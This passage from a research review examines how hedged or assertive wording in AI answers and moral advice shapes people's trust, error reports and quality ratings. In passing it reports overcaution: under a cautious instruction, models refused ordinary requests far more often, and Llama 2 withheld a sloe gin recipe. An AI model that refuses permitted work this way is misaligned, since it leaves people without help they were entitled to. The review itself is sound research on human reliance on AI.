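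Crowdworkers rated assertiveness under the heading "Persuasiveness", where the question was "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" People usually think a persuasive answer is a good one, so some of the correlation between the assertiveness and quality ratings could come from asking nearly the same question twice.

Both ratings could also depend on how much the model knows. A model that knows how to make sloe gin can give a complete recipe in a firm tone, while one that doesn't will tend to be vague and unhelpful. Length may contribute too, since crowdworkers preferred longer answers until they became repetitive.

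The hidden instructions give better evidence than the correlation because the researchers chose the tone. Authoritative answers scored slightly higher than baseline ones, and cautious answers scored lowest. However, the instructions changed more than the tone, so tone may not fully explain these differences.

### What else the cautious instruction changed

The experiments changed much more than tone. When asked cautiously how to make sloe gin, Command gave a disclaimer that it didn't know much about sloe gin, followed by instructions for regular gin. Llama 2 gave no recipe and suggested consulting a licensed distiller. Anyone who wanted a sloe gin recipe would rate both answers low, regardless of tone.

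The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main analysis of errors and report that including them doesn't significantly change the conclusions. However, if the models refused the requests they were most likely to get wrong, one would expect fewer errors in the remaining cautious answers. These answers also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. The experiment therefore measures the effect of cautious answers as a whole, which is broader than the tone effect defined earlier.

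The researchers who estimated the true error rates knew the hypothesis and could see the tone of every answer they checked. They acknowledge that their judgments were not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023 and, by the researchers' count, made a factual error in about a fifth of baseline answers. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot. This affects the percentages more than the main finding, which is about how people read.

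The tasks are a bigger obstacle to applying the result to moral advice, because hesitation may be appropriate when discussing a moral dilemma. Product descriptions and recipes should sound confident, so a low score for a hesitant one can be a fair judgment of the writing.

### Changing only the opening words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, avoided most of these problems. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four and wrong on four. In one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" in place of "Yes" or "No". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

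| Answers shown | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No system | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and willingness to use the system and increased accuracy, all by statistically significant amounts. The differences for impersonal hedges were not statistically significant.

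The gain in accuracy must have come from participants getting better at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones. The hedges did not show which answers were wrong, because they were added to randomly chosen answers, and disagreeing with the system at random would not have helped, since it was right exactly half the time. Participants could check answers, however, because they were free to use the internet. In the first-person group, they reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

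Participants in the first-person group also seem to have become warier of the system as a whole. Their accuracy was about the same on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%). The hedges served as a general reminder to check answers, which helps most when the system is often wrong and checking is easy. In this experiment, people with no system did slightly better than any group that had one.

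Participants did better with the hedging system but wanted to use it less. One complained that it was "very non-committal", so "I didn't feel I could trust it". This matters for ratings because a developer who went by willingness to use the system would have removed the hedges.

First-person hedges did better than impersonal ones in Oba and Berger's product comments but worse here, perhaps because "I'm not sure" expresses self-doubt, unlike "I'd argue".

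### Relying on an answer before reading it

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), participants saw a hard geography question and only the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", without the answer. They chose between relying on the reply and looking the answer up. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 bilingual people did the task in both that language and English.

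Participants relied on the most confident openings 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. The trivia questions came from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which reports English reliance rates of 96% for "I am certain it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely more on replies with no marker of certainty than on replies that stress certainty. If so, most of the difference between assertive and hedged wording comes from hedging reducing people's reliance. Hosking and colleagues' authoritative answers received slightly higher quality scores than the baseline, which is some evidence against this, but those answers differed from the baseline in more than tone.

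Whether participants relied too much on the models depends on how often the models were right. On a standard test of academic knowledge, 89% of the confident English answers from GPT-4o, the best of the three models, were right. Participants relied on confident English openings 66% of the time, which hardly looks excessive for that model, even allowing for the difference between the test and the trivia questions. But almost half of the smallest model's confident answers across all languages were wrong, so relying on it as often would be a serious mistake.

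The Japanese results show that how much doubt a hedge conveys depends on what readers are used to. The same bilingual people relied more on answers that opened with a hedge when the answers were in Japanese than when they were in English. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a Japanese "I think" probably conveys less doubt. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, where hedges made up 59% of the phrases marking how certain it was. By the same logic, people who use a model that hedges everything might learn to ignore its hedges.

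### Hedges that track errors and hedges that do not

A hedge is informative if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Bayes' rule shows how much a reader should learn from it:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{hedge})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{hedge})} = \frac{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

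The first fraction on the right-hand side measures how informative the hedge is. Kim and colleagues set it to 1 by design, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. It was also close to 1 for the models in Rathi and colleagues' study. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was confident, and the two Llama models showed no significant difference.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured language models' internal certainty about their answers and had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Participants then estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. When the wording matched the model's internal certainty, their estimates were more accurate and they were better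 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Longer explanations also made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Caveats add length, so adding one could raise confidence in an answer regardless of its content.

Showing people a model's uncertainty does not always make them more doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants' confidence in a model's answers did not differ significantly among four conditions, and showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words) led people to agree with the model more.

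*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) reports the most direct experimental comparison of well-placed and badly placed hedges. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and a model picks one and places it. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept each placement. Most participants could not see the board, and the model had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

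Some participants saw the model's original messages, and others saw messages with a precise description of the piece the model had picked. Two further groups saw the descriptions with hedges added. For one group, the researchers hedged only wrong placements, about half of them. For the other, they added hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was high. The last two columns in the table below are approximate because they apply the formulas for sensitivity and threshold to the average acceptance rates and count any response other than acceptance as an error report.

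| Message | Accepted wrong placements | Accepted correct placements | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% | 79.0% | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| With description | 57.1% | 78.6% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| With description, hedges on errors only | 36.4% | 73.7% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| With description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 50.2% | 60.1% | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Both kinds of hedge lowered participants' threshold for objecting by almost the same amount. Participants' sensitivity rose when the hedges were on errors. When the hedges followed the model's uncertainty, it fell below the level for descriptions alone, though this fall was not statistically significant on the researchers' own measures.

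The effect is clearest in the placements that carried a hedge. When the researchers hedged only wrong placements, acceptance of those placements fell from 59% to 34%. When they used the model's uncertainty to choose which placements to hedge, some correct ones were hedged by mistake, and acceptance of these fell from 87% to 49%. The second drop is larger, but it concerns only 13 placements and the researchers did not test it for significance. Participants apparently trusted the hedge in both cases, as they had no way of knowing how accurate the hedging was.

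Neither version is quite what a real model would produce. Hedging only the errors requires already knowing the answers. The model's own hedges were unusually poor in this experiment. About 64% of all placements were wrong, and 69% of the hedges fell on wrong placements, so random hedging would have done nearly as well. In the larger set of recordings these exchanges came from, the model's stated confidence did distinguish right placements from wrong ones to some extent.

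The description deserves as much attention as the hedges because it cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points without reducing acceptance of correct ones. The model sounded just as confident, but participants could compare the description with the original request. A reason or a specific caveat in moral advice may help in a similar way, because readers can judge whether it fits their case.

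Hosking and colleagues' instruction made the models sound unsure of every topic, including those they could answer correctly, so the crowdworkers' extra suspicion of the cautious answers was misplaced. The same suspicion would be reasonable toward a person who hedges only when unsure, as the confidence heuristic assumes people do.

Nobody has a list of wrong moral verdicts to hedge, but a hedge can still show which claims behind a verdict are uncertain. In the affair example, "your colleague may be mistaken" identifies a claim that could be false and that the woman could check before she speaks to her friend. The hedged answer in that example puts "perhaps" or "possibly" before every claim, so she can't tell from it which one to check.

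## Experiments that change the tone of moral reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, first posted in November 2025 and since revised) is the closest thing to a direct test of confident wording in moral reasoning. Park and colleagues took finished explanations of moral judgments, changed only the words that express certainty, and looked at whether people still reported errors. Hosking and colleagues had models write a separate answer for each tone, so the content changed along with the tone.

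### How the researchers built the explanations

The researchers started with 400 scenarios from MORALISE, a collection of moral scenarios that each combine a picture with a short description. The scenarios are labeled as morally wrong or not, based on annotators' consensus. A model explained each scenario step by step and gave a verdict. The researchers instructed it to describe only what the picture and text showed and to skip no important step. They checked the explanations and had the model redo any that contained an error.

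They then planted errors in some of the explanations. For an omission, they deleted a sentence the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap. In the affair example, this might remove the point that the friend is making plans based on a false belief, so that the advice jumps from the affair to the duty to tell her. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence the verdict depended on so that it conflicted with an earlier one. The explanation might then describe the friend as both knowing and not knowing about the affair. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the text supported. This might be that she once asked the colleague to keep an eye on her husband.

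Some explanations ended in a verdict that matched the MORALISE label, and others ended in the opposite verdict. Below, "right" and "wrong" refer only to whether a verdict matches the label, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels are not the moral truth.

Each of 800 American crowdworkers read one explanation in hedged, neutral or confident wording (this report calls confident wording "assertive"). They answered the questions about error, agreement and trust described earlier. They did not rate the quality of the reasoning itself. Error reports are the closest measure of it, but a reader can think an argument is weak without finding a factual or logical error in it.

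### Fewer error reports, about the same trust

| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Assertive | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The tone effect (the assertive result minus the hedged one) is −9.9 percentage points for error reports, +0.08 for agreement and +0.14 for trust. Assertive wording made people less likely to report an error, but it did not noticeably increase their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system.

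Compared with neutral wording, boosters lowered error reports by 6.5 points in the revision, and hedges raised them by 3.4. The increase from hedges is doubtful, because hedged explanations drew slightly fewer reports than neutral ones in the November version. Averaged across right and wrong verdicts, the November rates were 50.3% for neutral wording, 49.0% for hedged and 41.6% for assertive. The drop under assertive wording appears in both versions. The small differences in agreement are as unreliable as the effect of hedges on error reports, because assertive wording had the lowest average in November and hedged wording has the lowest in the revision. Trust was lowest for hedged wording both times, though in November it was less than 0.05 below neutral.

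In contrast, Rathi and colleagues found that on factual questions, hedges seemed to account for most of the difference in how much people relied on an answer. The two results may be compatible. Park and colleagues' neutral wording already contained mild hedges such as "likely", so adding more may have made little difference. People may also consider hedges when deciding whether to rely on an answer, but not when judging whether an argument contains a mistake.

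The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and its coefficient for assertive wording was −0.49. Coefficients in such a model are changes in the logarithm of the odds, so the exponential turns this one into an odds ratio:

$$e^{-0.49} \approx 0.61$$

The odds of a report are the probability of a report divided by the probability of no report. At the neutral rate of 47.0%, the odds are $0.47/0.53 \approx 0.89$. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.61 gives odds of 0.54, or a probability of about 35%. The odds are therefore 39% lower, but here that means only about 25% fewer reports.

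The observed rate under assertive wording was 40.5%, well above 35%. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.77 against neutral wording and 0.67 against hedged wording. The gap has two likely causes. The regression adjusts for each scenario's difficulty, which tends to push odds ratios further from 1 than a plain average does. It also allows the effect of tone to differ by type of error and by verdict, so with the usual coding, the main coefficient describes one baseline combination of these rather than the average reader. The raw percentages give a better estimate of the typical size of the effect.

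These gaps are also fairly noisy. If the 800 people were evenly divided, about 267 read each wording, and a raw gap of 6.5 points would occur by chance about 13% of the time even if boosters had no effect. The 9.9-point gap between assertive and hedged wording would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The regression is a more sensitive test because it accounts for the type of error, and the researchers state that the effects they report are significant after correction for multiple comparisons unless they note otherwise. Assertive wording probably did reduce error reports, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

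### Did readers miss more errors or accuse less?

Park and colleagues call their outcome "detection" and conclude that confident wording makes people less sensitive to flawed logic. Supporting that conclusion requires figures for flawed texts alone, or better, separate figures for flawed and sound texts, but the averages by wording seem to mix the two. Here are the reports broken down by reasoning and verdict, averaged over wordings.

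| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Agreement, right verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

The average report rate is 57.5% for the flawed explanations and 47.0% for all explanations. The rates for the three wordings average 46%, which suggests that they cover all the explanations, not just the flawed ones. The November version makes this nearly certain because it splits the tone results by verdict. For right verdicts, the average is 35.3% across the three wordings, 35.3% across all four kinds of reasoning, and 45.7% across the three flawed kinds. For wrong verdicts, the corresponding averages are 58.6%, 58.8% and 69.3%.

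About a quarter of the "detection" figure for each wording therefore comes from people who read a sound explanation, where any reported error was a false alarm. Boosters could have lowered the figure by making real errors harder to notice, by discouraging false alarms, or both. The table below shows two possibilities that fit the published totals equally well. Its first row uses the averages across all wordings in place of figures for neutral wording, which is reasonable because the overall rates are the same.

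| Case | Errors reported in flawed texts | Errors reported in sound texts | All texts | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (stand-in) | 57.5% | 15.5% | 47.0% | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Assertive, only the threshold rises | 50.2% | 11.5% | 40.5% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Assertive, false alarms stay the same | 48.8% | 15.5% | 40.5% | 0.99 | 0.52 |

Sensitivity is unchanged in the first assertive case and lower in the second, but the two cases differ by only 4 percentage points in the false-alarm rate and by even less in the hit rate. Only about 67 people can have read a sound explanation in each wording, and reliably distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 11.5% from one of 15.5% would take roughly 1,100 per wording. Even a full breakdown of the data would probably not show whether assertive wording lowers sensitivity.

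In both cases, readers report 7 to 9 percentage points fewer of the flaws when the text contains boosters. It is unknown whether boosters also lead readers to report fewer flaws that aren't there.

### The verdict and the response threshold

In the same data, readers reported far fewer errors when the verdict was right, and they also made far fewer false accusations. Park and colleagues interpret the drop in reported errors as a lack of scrutiny by people who agreed with the outcome, but report rates can be misleading on their own.

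For right verdicts, the hit rate was 45.7% and the false-alarm rate was 4% ($d'$ = 1.64, $c$ = 0.93). For wrong verdicts, the rates were 69.3% and 27% ($d'$ = 1.12, $c$ = 0.05). At these rates, readers given equal numbers of sound and flawed texts would classify 71% of them correctly for either verdict. The higher $d'$ for right verdicts depends on the 4% false-alarm rate, which is about four people if 100 read those texts, so it might not replicate. Readers who disliked the verdict were more likely to say that there was an error, whether or not there was one, but these results don't indicate that readers who liked the verdict were worse at spotting bad reasoning.

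The researchers partly accept this in their appendix and suggest that some participants treated disagreement with the verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning. For sound explanations alone, changing the verdict raised error reports from 4% to 27%, more than three times the raw effect of boosters. Someone who believes that marriages are private will probably find more "errors" in the advice to tell the friend, regardless of its tone.

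### Missing steps

Omissions were the hardest flaw to notice, and the researchers report that boosters reduced error reports most for omissions. This is the best hint in the data that assertive wording does more than raise the threshold for reporting a flaw. A uniform rise of the size worked out above would cut reports by about 7 points for each type of flaw. A larger drop for omissions would mean that boosters conceal gaps in particular. "Clearly, you should tell her" may lead a reader to think the reason is too obvious to state, while a contradiction remains visible whatever adverb is added. But with about 67 readers for each combination of wording and flaw, a difference of a few points between types of flaw could easily be chance.

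Among people who read a correct verdict with an omission, 42% missed the omission and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher. The figure was 11% for contradictions and 9% for hallucinations. The reported 95% interval for the 42% is 36% to 48%, but if 100 people read those texts, it should be about 33% to 52%. Even with the wider interval, the figure for omissions is clearly higher than those for the other flaws.

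It's less clear that all of these people made a mistake. The November version notes that readers may have considered some of the missing steps too obvious to mention. Ordinary moral advice leaves out most of its premises. For example, someone who says "she's your friend" doesn't need to add that friends deserve honesty. A reader who supplies the missing step and finds nothing wrong has arguably understood the argument.

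The wording of the question may also have contributed. The question was about "a factual or logical error", and not everyone would count a missing premise as one. When the researchers put the same question to a model, it caught only 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. When they added definitions of the three types of flaw, it caught 79% of omissions and still wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. When they also told it to look for missing premises, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. People might respond to the definitions in a similar way, but the researchers didn't give them any in this experiment.

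The material also limits what we can conclude about advice from this experiment. Participants judged whether something in a picture was wrong, not what to do. The explanations began with what was visible, so some of the boosters and hedges presumably modified descriptions of the picture rather than moral claims. A reader can check a description like "the man is clearly angry" against the picture, which isn't possible for a moral claim like "Clearly, you owe her the truth."

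### Advice with the argument removed

Readers who don't notice that a premise has been deleted may not have been relying much on the reasons. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* by deleting the whole argument.

Their participants faced a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before answering, they read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Half of the versions kept ChatGPT's argument, and the others kept only the sentence with the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". They analyzed the answers of the 1,269 people who could correctly identify the advisor and the advice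 afterwards.

| Stated source and advice | Judged pushing right, with argument | Judged pushing right, without argument |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, for | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor, against | 18% | 19% |

The recommendation had a very large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from adding an argument. For advice from ChatGPT, the gap between people advised for and against pushing was 43 points with the argument and 54 without it. Each comparison of advice with and without an argument involved roughly 290 to 350 people, so the researchers could have missed a real difference of several points, but it's hard to see any sign in these numbers that arguments help.

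Krügel and colleagues think that people welcome advice as an easy way out of a painful choice and rationalize the choice afterwards. This would explain why a recommendation works even without reasons. This tendency may be specific to the dilemma, in which both options are terrible and few people have relevant experience.

Participants who followed the advice did, however, find it more plausible when it came with an argument. After giving their own judgment, they rated the advice's plausibility from 0 to 6. ChatGPT's advice averaged 4.31 with an argument and 3.49 without, while the moral advisor's averaged 3.79 and 3.13. These plausibility ratings are closer to what a model's developers collect, because a preference label records the rater's opinion of an answer, not whether the rater followed it.

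### Good, absent and absurd reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used dilemmas that people might ask a chatbot about. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. In their third study, 663 people in Britain first gave their view on a 100-point slider between the selfish and the altruistic option. They then asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was actually GPT-4o. Its advice on the original dilemma always favored the selfish option, and participants answered again after reading it.

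One group got sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another got a recommendation without reasons, plus a restatement of the facts to match the length. The last group got absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and a prediction from fortune-telling squirrels.

A recommendation without reasons moved people 6.94 points toward the selfish option. Adding sensible reasons moved them roughly 10 points, as implied by the two groups' combined average of 8.4, but this was not significantly better. Absurd reasons moved people 6.93 points away from the advice, though Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. They conclude that people check moral advice for obvious faults and defer to it if they find none.

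This fits Park and colleagues' results quite well. An argument with a missing premise can easily pass a quick check, while one with a contradiction or an invented fact often doesn't. So boosters might help most when an argument has a flaw that a quick reader could overlook.

The experiment didn't hold tone constant. In the absurd advice on the laptop, the sale was "definitely the best option", while in the sensible version the uncle "will likely understand". The most assertive text was therefore the one that backfired. The effect of "definitely" can't be separated from that of the squirrels, but the confident wording evidently wasn't enough to make up for the absurd content.

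As with the trolley problem, reasons affected ratings more than they affected judgments. People rated AdviceAI's quality and trustworthiness highest when it gave sensible reasons, lower when it gave only a recommendation, and lowest when it gave absurd reasons. Those who read sensible reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink their answer, although their answers had not moved significantly further.

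The adviser's record had a similar effect in the second study, with 490 people. Half of them first received useless answers from AdviceAI. One person who asked about teammates who weren't doing their share was told to try daily interpretive dance and potted plants. All participants then saw competent advice on the dilemma and rated AdviceAI's quality from −50 to 50. The average rating was 0.6 among people who had received the useless answers and 30.5 among the others. The advice nevertheless changed the two groups' judgments by similar amounts. In the witness experiments, listeners believed a confident speaker less after learning that she had made a mistake. Here the useless answers did not detectably reduce AdviceAI's influence, perhaps because they were on other topics and readers could see that the new advice made sense.

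The recommendation itself affected ratings most. In the first study, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written for six everyday dilemmas. Each piece of advice was four sentences long and gave reasons. People who read altruistic advice rated its quality at 78.9 on a 100-point scale, while those who read selfish advice rated it at 39.2. The difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, nearly nine times the effect of certainty in the restaurant replication. Some of the difference may be deserved, since the selfish arguments could have been worse. One defended breaking a promise to an uncle as a smart financial move. Even so, researchers can learn little about tone by comparing a hedged answer with an assertive one if the two also recommend different things.

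### The experiment that is still missing

No experiment appears to have varied only the hedging in text-only moral advice and asked human readers to rate the reasoning. Park and colleagues varied hedging in explanations of pictures and asked about errors. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues used written moral advice but varied the reasons. A simulation from June 2026 tested moral advisers that sustain uncertainty instead of resolving it, but it used language models as the users. It can show how one model responds to another's expressed uncertainty, but it can't replace a study with people.

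The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Each reader would see one version of the advice about the affair, with boosters, hedges or neither, and some versions would contain a planted flaw. Readers would give their own view of the case first, and rate the reasoning before being asked about errors or trust.

If tone has about as large an effect as it did in the restaurant replication (0.18 standard deviations), an experiment comparing two wordings needs about 485 readers per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Park and colleagues had about 267 readers per wording, so they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.24 standard deviations or more. Their nearly equal scores for agreement and trust are therefore compatible with a small advantage or disadvantage for assertive wording.

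## Blind comparisons of moral advice from models and people

Several research teams have asked people to judge moral writing by models and by humans without saying which was which, and people have usually rated the models' writing as highly as the humans' or higher. For these results to suggest that raters like hedges, the model's answers in a given study must contain more hedges than the human ones. We can't assume they do just because language models have a reputation for hedging. In some of these studies, the researchers' instructions and edits changed how certain the model sounded.

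### GPT-4 under orders to be direct

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 286 American adults compare ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral transgressions, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a philosophy undergraduate wrote the other. The researchers chose the best passages from 68 students but kept GPT-4's first answer to each prompt. Only seven participants guessed that a machine had written any of the passages.

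For each pair, participants picked the better passage on ten qualities or said they had no preference. GPT-4's lead on a quality is the number of pairs it won minus the number it lost, so six wins, three losses and a draw would give a lead of three. Its average lead was 2.96 on intelligence, 2.40 on rationality, 2.10 on agreement, 1.54 on trustworthiness and 1.17 on virtue. It had no lead on compassion.

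GPT-4's original answers were much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to answer "as directly as possible" and in at most 600 characters. These instructions were meant to shorten the answers, but they probably also made GPT-4 drop caveats. The researchers then deleted self-referencing phrases such as "In my opinion" from both sets of answers. Almost all of GPT-4's answers had opened with such a phrase, perhaps because the question asked for an opinion. As a result, participants read more assertive answers than GPT-4 had written.

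First-person hedges can't explain GPT-4's lead, because the researchers had removed them. Words like "may" or "perhaps" could have remained, but neither passage in the article's example pair contains one. Both call the robbery wrong in their first sentence. The student describes the victim as "hard-working", which nothing in the scenario supports. GPT-4's passage cites the victim's right to safety and autonomy, and adds that spending the money on drugs perpetuates addiction. It has more reasons and no invented detail, so a reader could easily prefer it for its content alone.

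GPT-4's lead was also larger on the moral transgressions (a median of 0.9 on a scale that runs to 5) than on the breaches of convention (0.4). Hedges would be more natural for the breaches of convention, because it's debatable whether wearing a T-shirt to a funeral is wrong. If raters had preferred GPT-4 because they liked hedges, its lead might have been larger on those acts instead. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because there were just five acts of each kind.

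The title of a published comment on the experiment, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. Style includes vocabulary, formality and sentence structure as well as certainty, so style could explain the preference even if certainty played no part. Aharoni and colleagues doubt that style and content can be separated cleanly, because people use word choice to judge a message's meaning and quality.

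### GPT-4 imitating the columnist

Meincke and colleagues controlled style differently, by showing GPT-4 a sample of the human adviser's writing. The adviser was Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. The sample was his reply to one dilemma, and GPT-4 answered 20 others that the column had published after the model's release, so it couldn't have learned the answers in training. Its answers were similar in length to Appiah's.

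Participants who rated one answer at a time on a seven-point scale rated the model's answers 0.11 points higher than the human answers (95% interval −0.26 to 0.48). Other participants chose between the two answers to the same dilemma. The intervals below are converted from the researchers' regression estimates and describe a typical participant and dilemma.

| Participants | Chose the model's advice | 95% interval |
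|---|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited online | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| MBA students | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% | 34–75% |
| All | 57% | 50–64% |

Only the laypeople showed a clear preference. Experts should be better at spotting weak arguments, but only 11 made these choices, and their interval ranges from a strong preference for Appiah to a strong preference for the model. An earlier working paper by Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, describes the same comparison, so the second result comes from a later experiment. In that experiment, 212 laypeople made blind choices about the same 20 dilemmas and chose the model's advice 53.7% of the time. The model's advantage in usefulness ratings was again 0.11 points.

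Copying Appiah's style presumably meant copying some of the ways he uses hedges and caveats. If the two sides hedged equally often and in the same ways, hedging could not have given either an advantage, however strongly raters felt about it. A near tie would then be little evidence of whether raters like hedges.

The imitation wasn't perfect, however. In the later experiment, one group chose between advice from a human expert and an AI before reading any, and another chose after reading both answers with the sources labeled. Overall, the first group chose the AI 27% of the time and the second 47%, but on four dilemmas the second group chose it less often than the first. Looking back at those four, Meincke and colleagues noticed that Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while the model's advice was more abstract.

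This may mean that readers penalize advice that stops short of a directive, which would fit persuasion research in which messages without a conclusion do poorly. But the researchers found the pattern by reading the texts afterwards, and the same four dilemmas were also less emotional than the rest. One was about moving unattended beach gear. People may have been unusually willing to ask a model about that to begin with, so their willingness had more room to fall. These participants also knew which answer was the model's.

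### Default answers and "balance"

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, took 50 questions from ten advice columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist, and asked GPT-4 to respond to each without specifying a tone. About 400 people each read one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's, then said which was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better. They chose ChatGPT's answer more often on all five measures.

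Its answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, so the researchers ran a second survey in which ChatGPT had to stay within the columnist's length. It won on all five questions again. The article plots the percentages without printing them, but the published test statistics imply that in this second survey about 75% of participants found ChatGPT more balanced and 73% found it better. (The same calculation gives 85% for the share who would rather have a human answer their own questions, which is the figure the researchers report.)

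Of these ratings, "more balanced" comes closest to measuring caveats. The caveated answer about the affair considers more than one side, so a reader might well call it balanced. The same reader might also say this of the answer that withholds a verdict, or of any answer that sounds calm. Newspaper columnists write partly to entertain, and a witty or scolding reply can seem unbalanced even if it contains no boosters.

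The high score for balance also doesn't show that balance made people prefer ChatGPT's answers. Each participant answered all five questions about the same two texts, and someone who liked ChatGPT's answer could have favored it on every question. The implied percentages support this suspicion because they range only from 69% for empathy to 77% for completeness. Howe and colleagues didn't measure hedges or caveats in either set of answers.

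The researchers removed phrases that revealed the author, such as "I am a chatbot". If ChatGPT had written "as an AI, I can't know everything about your situation", this edit could have removed the caveat along with the reference to being an AI. Even the default answers may therefore have been a little more assertive in the study than in ordinary use of ChatGPT.

GPT-4o, a later model, did better against Appiah than GPT-4 had. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) ran two comparisons in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults first rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other participants. Then 900 people compared advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist and rated GPT-4o's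 as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

Extra caveats should have made GPT-4o's advice seem more nuanced. It seemed more thoughtful but not more nuanced, so caveats are less likely to explain its higher scores. This evidence isn't strong, because a philosopher's column probably already has many caveats, and a tie could mean that both sides had many. In the researchers' text analysis, GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could account for part of its advantage, according to The Decoder. Neither kind of language is the same as certainty. For example, "It's wonderful that you care about her, and honesty matters here" uses both but has no hedge or booster.

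A model that wrote in its own style beat Appiah on most ratings, and a model that imitated his style roughly tied with him. Style could explain the difference, but the two teams also used different models, dilemmas and questions. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have had some of the columns in its training data.

### The same reply before and after polishing

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, compared models' replies with popular comments on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The topic was well-being rather than right and wrong, but unlike in the moral comparisons, the raters were people who give everyday advice at work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counselors. They didn't know who had written each reply, and in the first study they ranked replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human comments.

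GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered under the same instructions, but GPT-4o outscored GPT-5 on every measure except one about pleasing the reader at the expense of objectivity. A preference for one model's tone over a human's may therefore not extend to other models. The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may hedge more or less.

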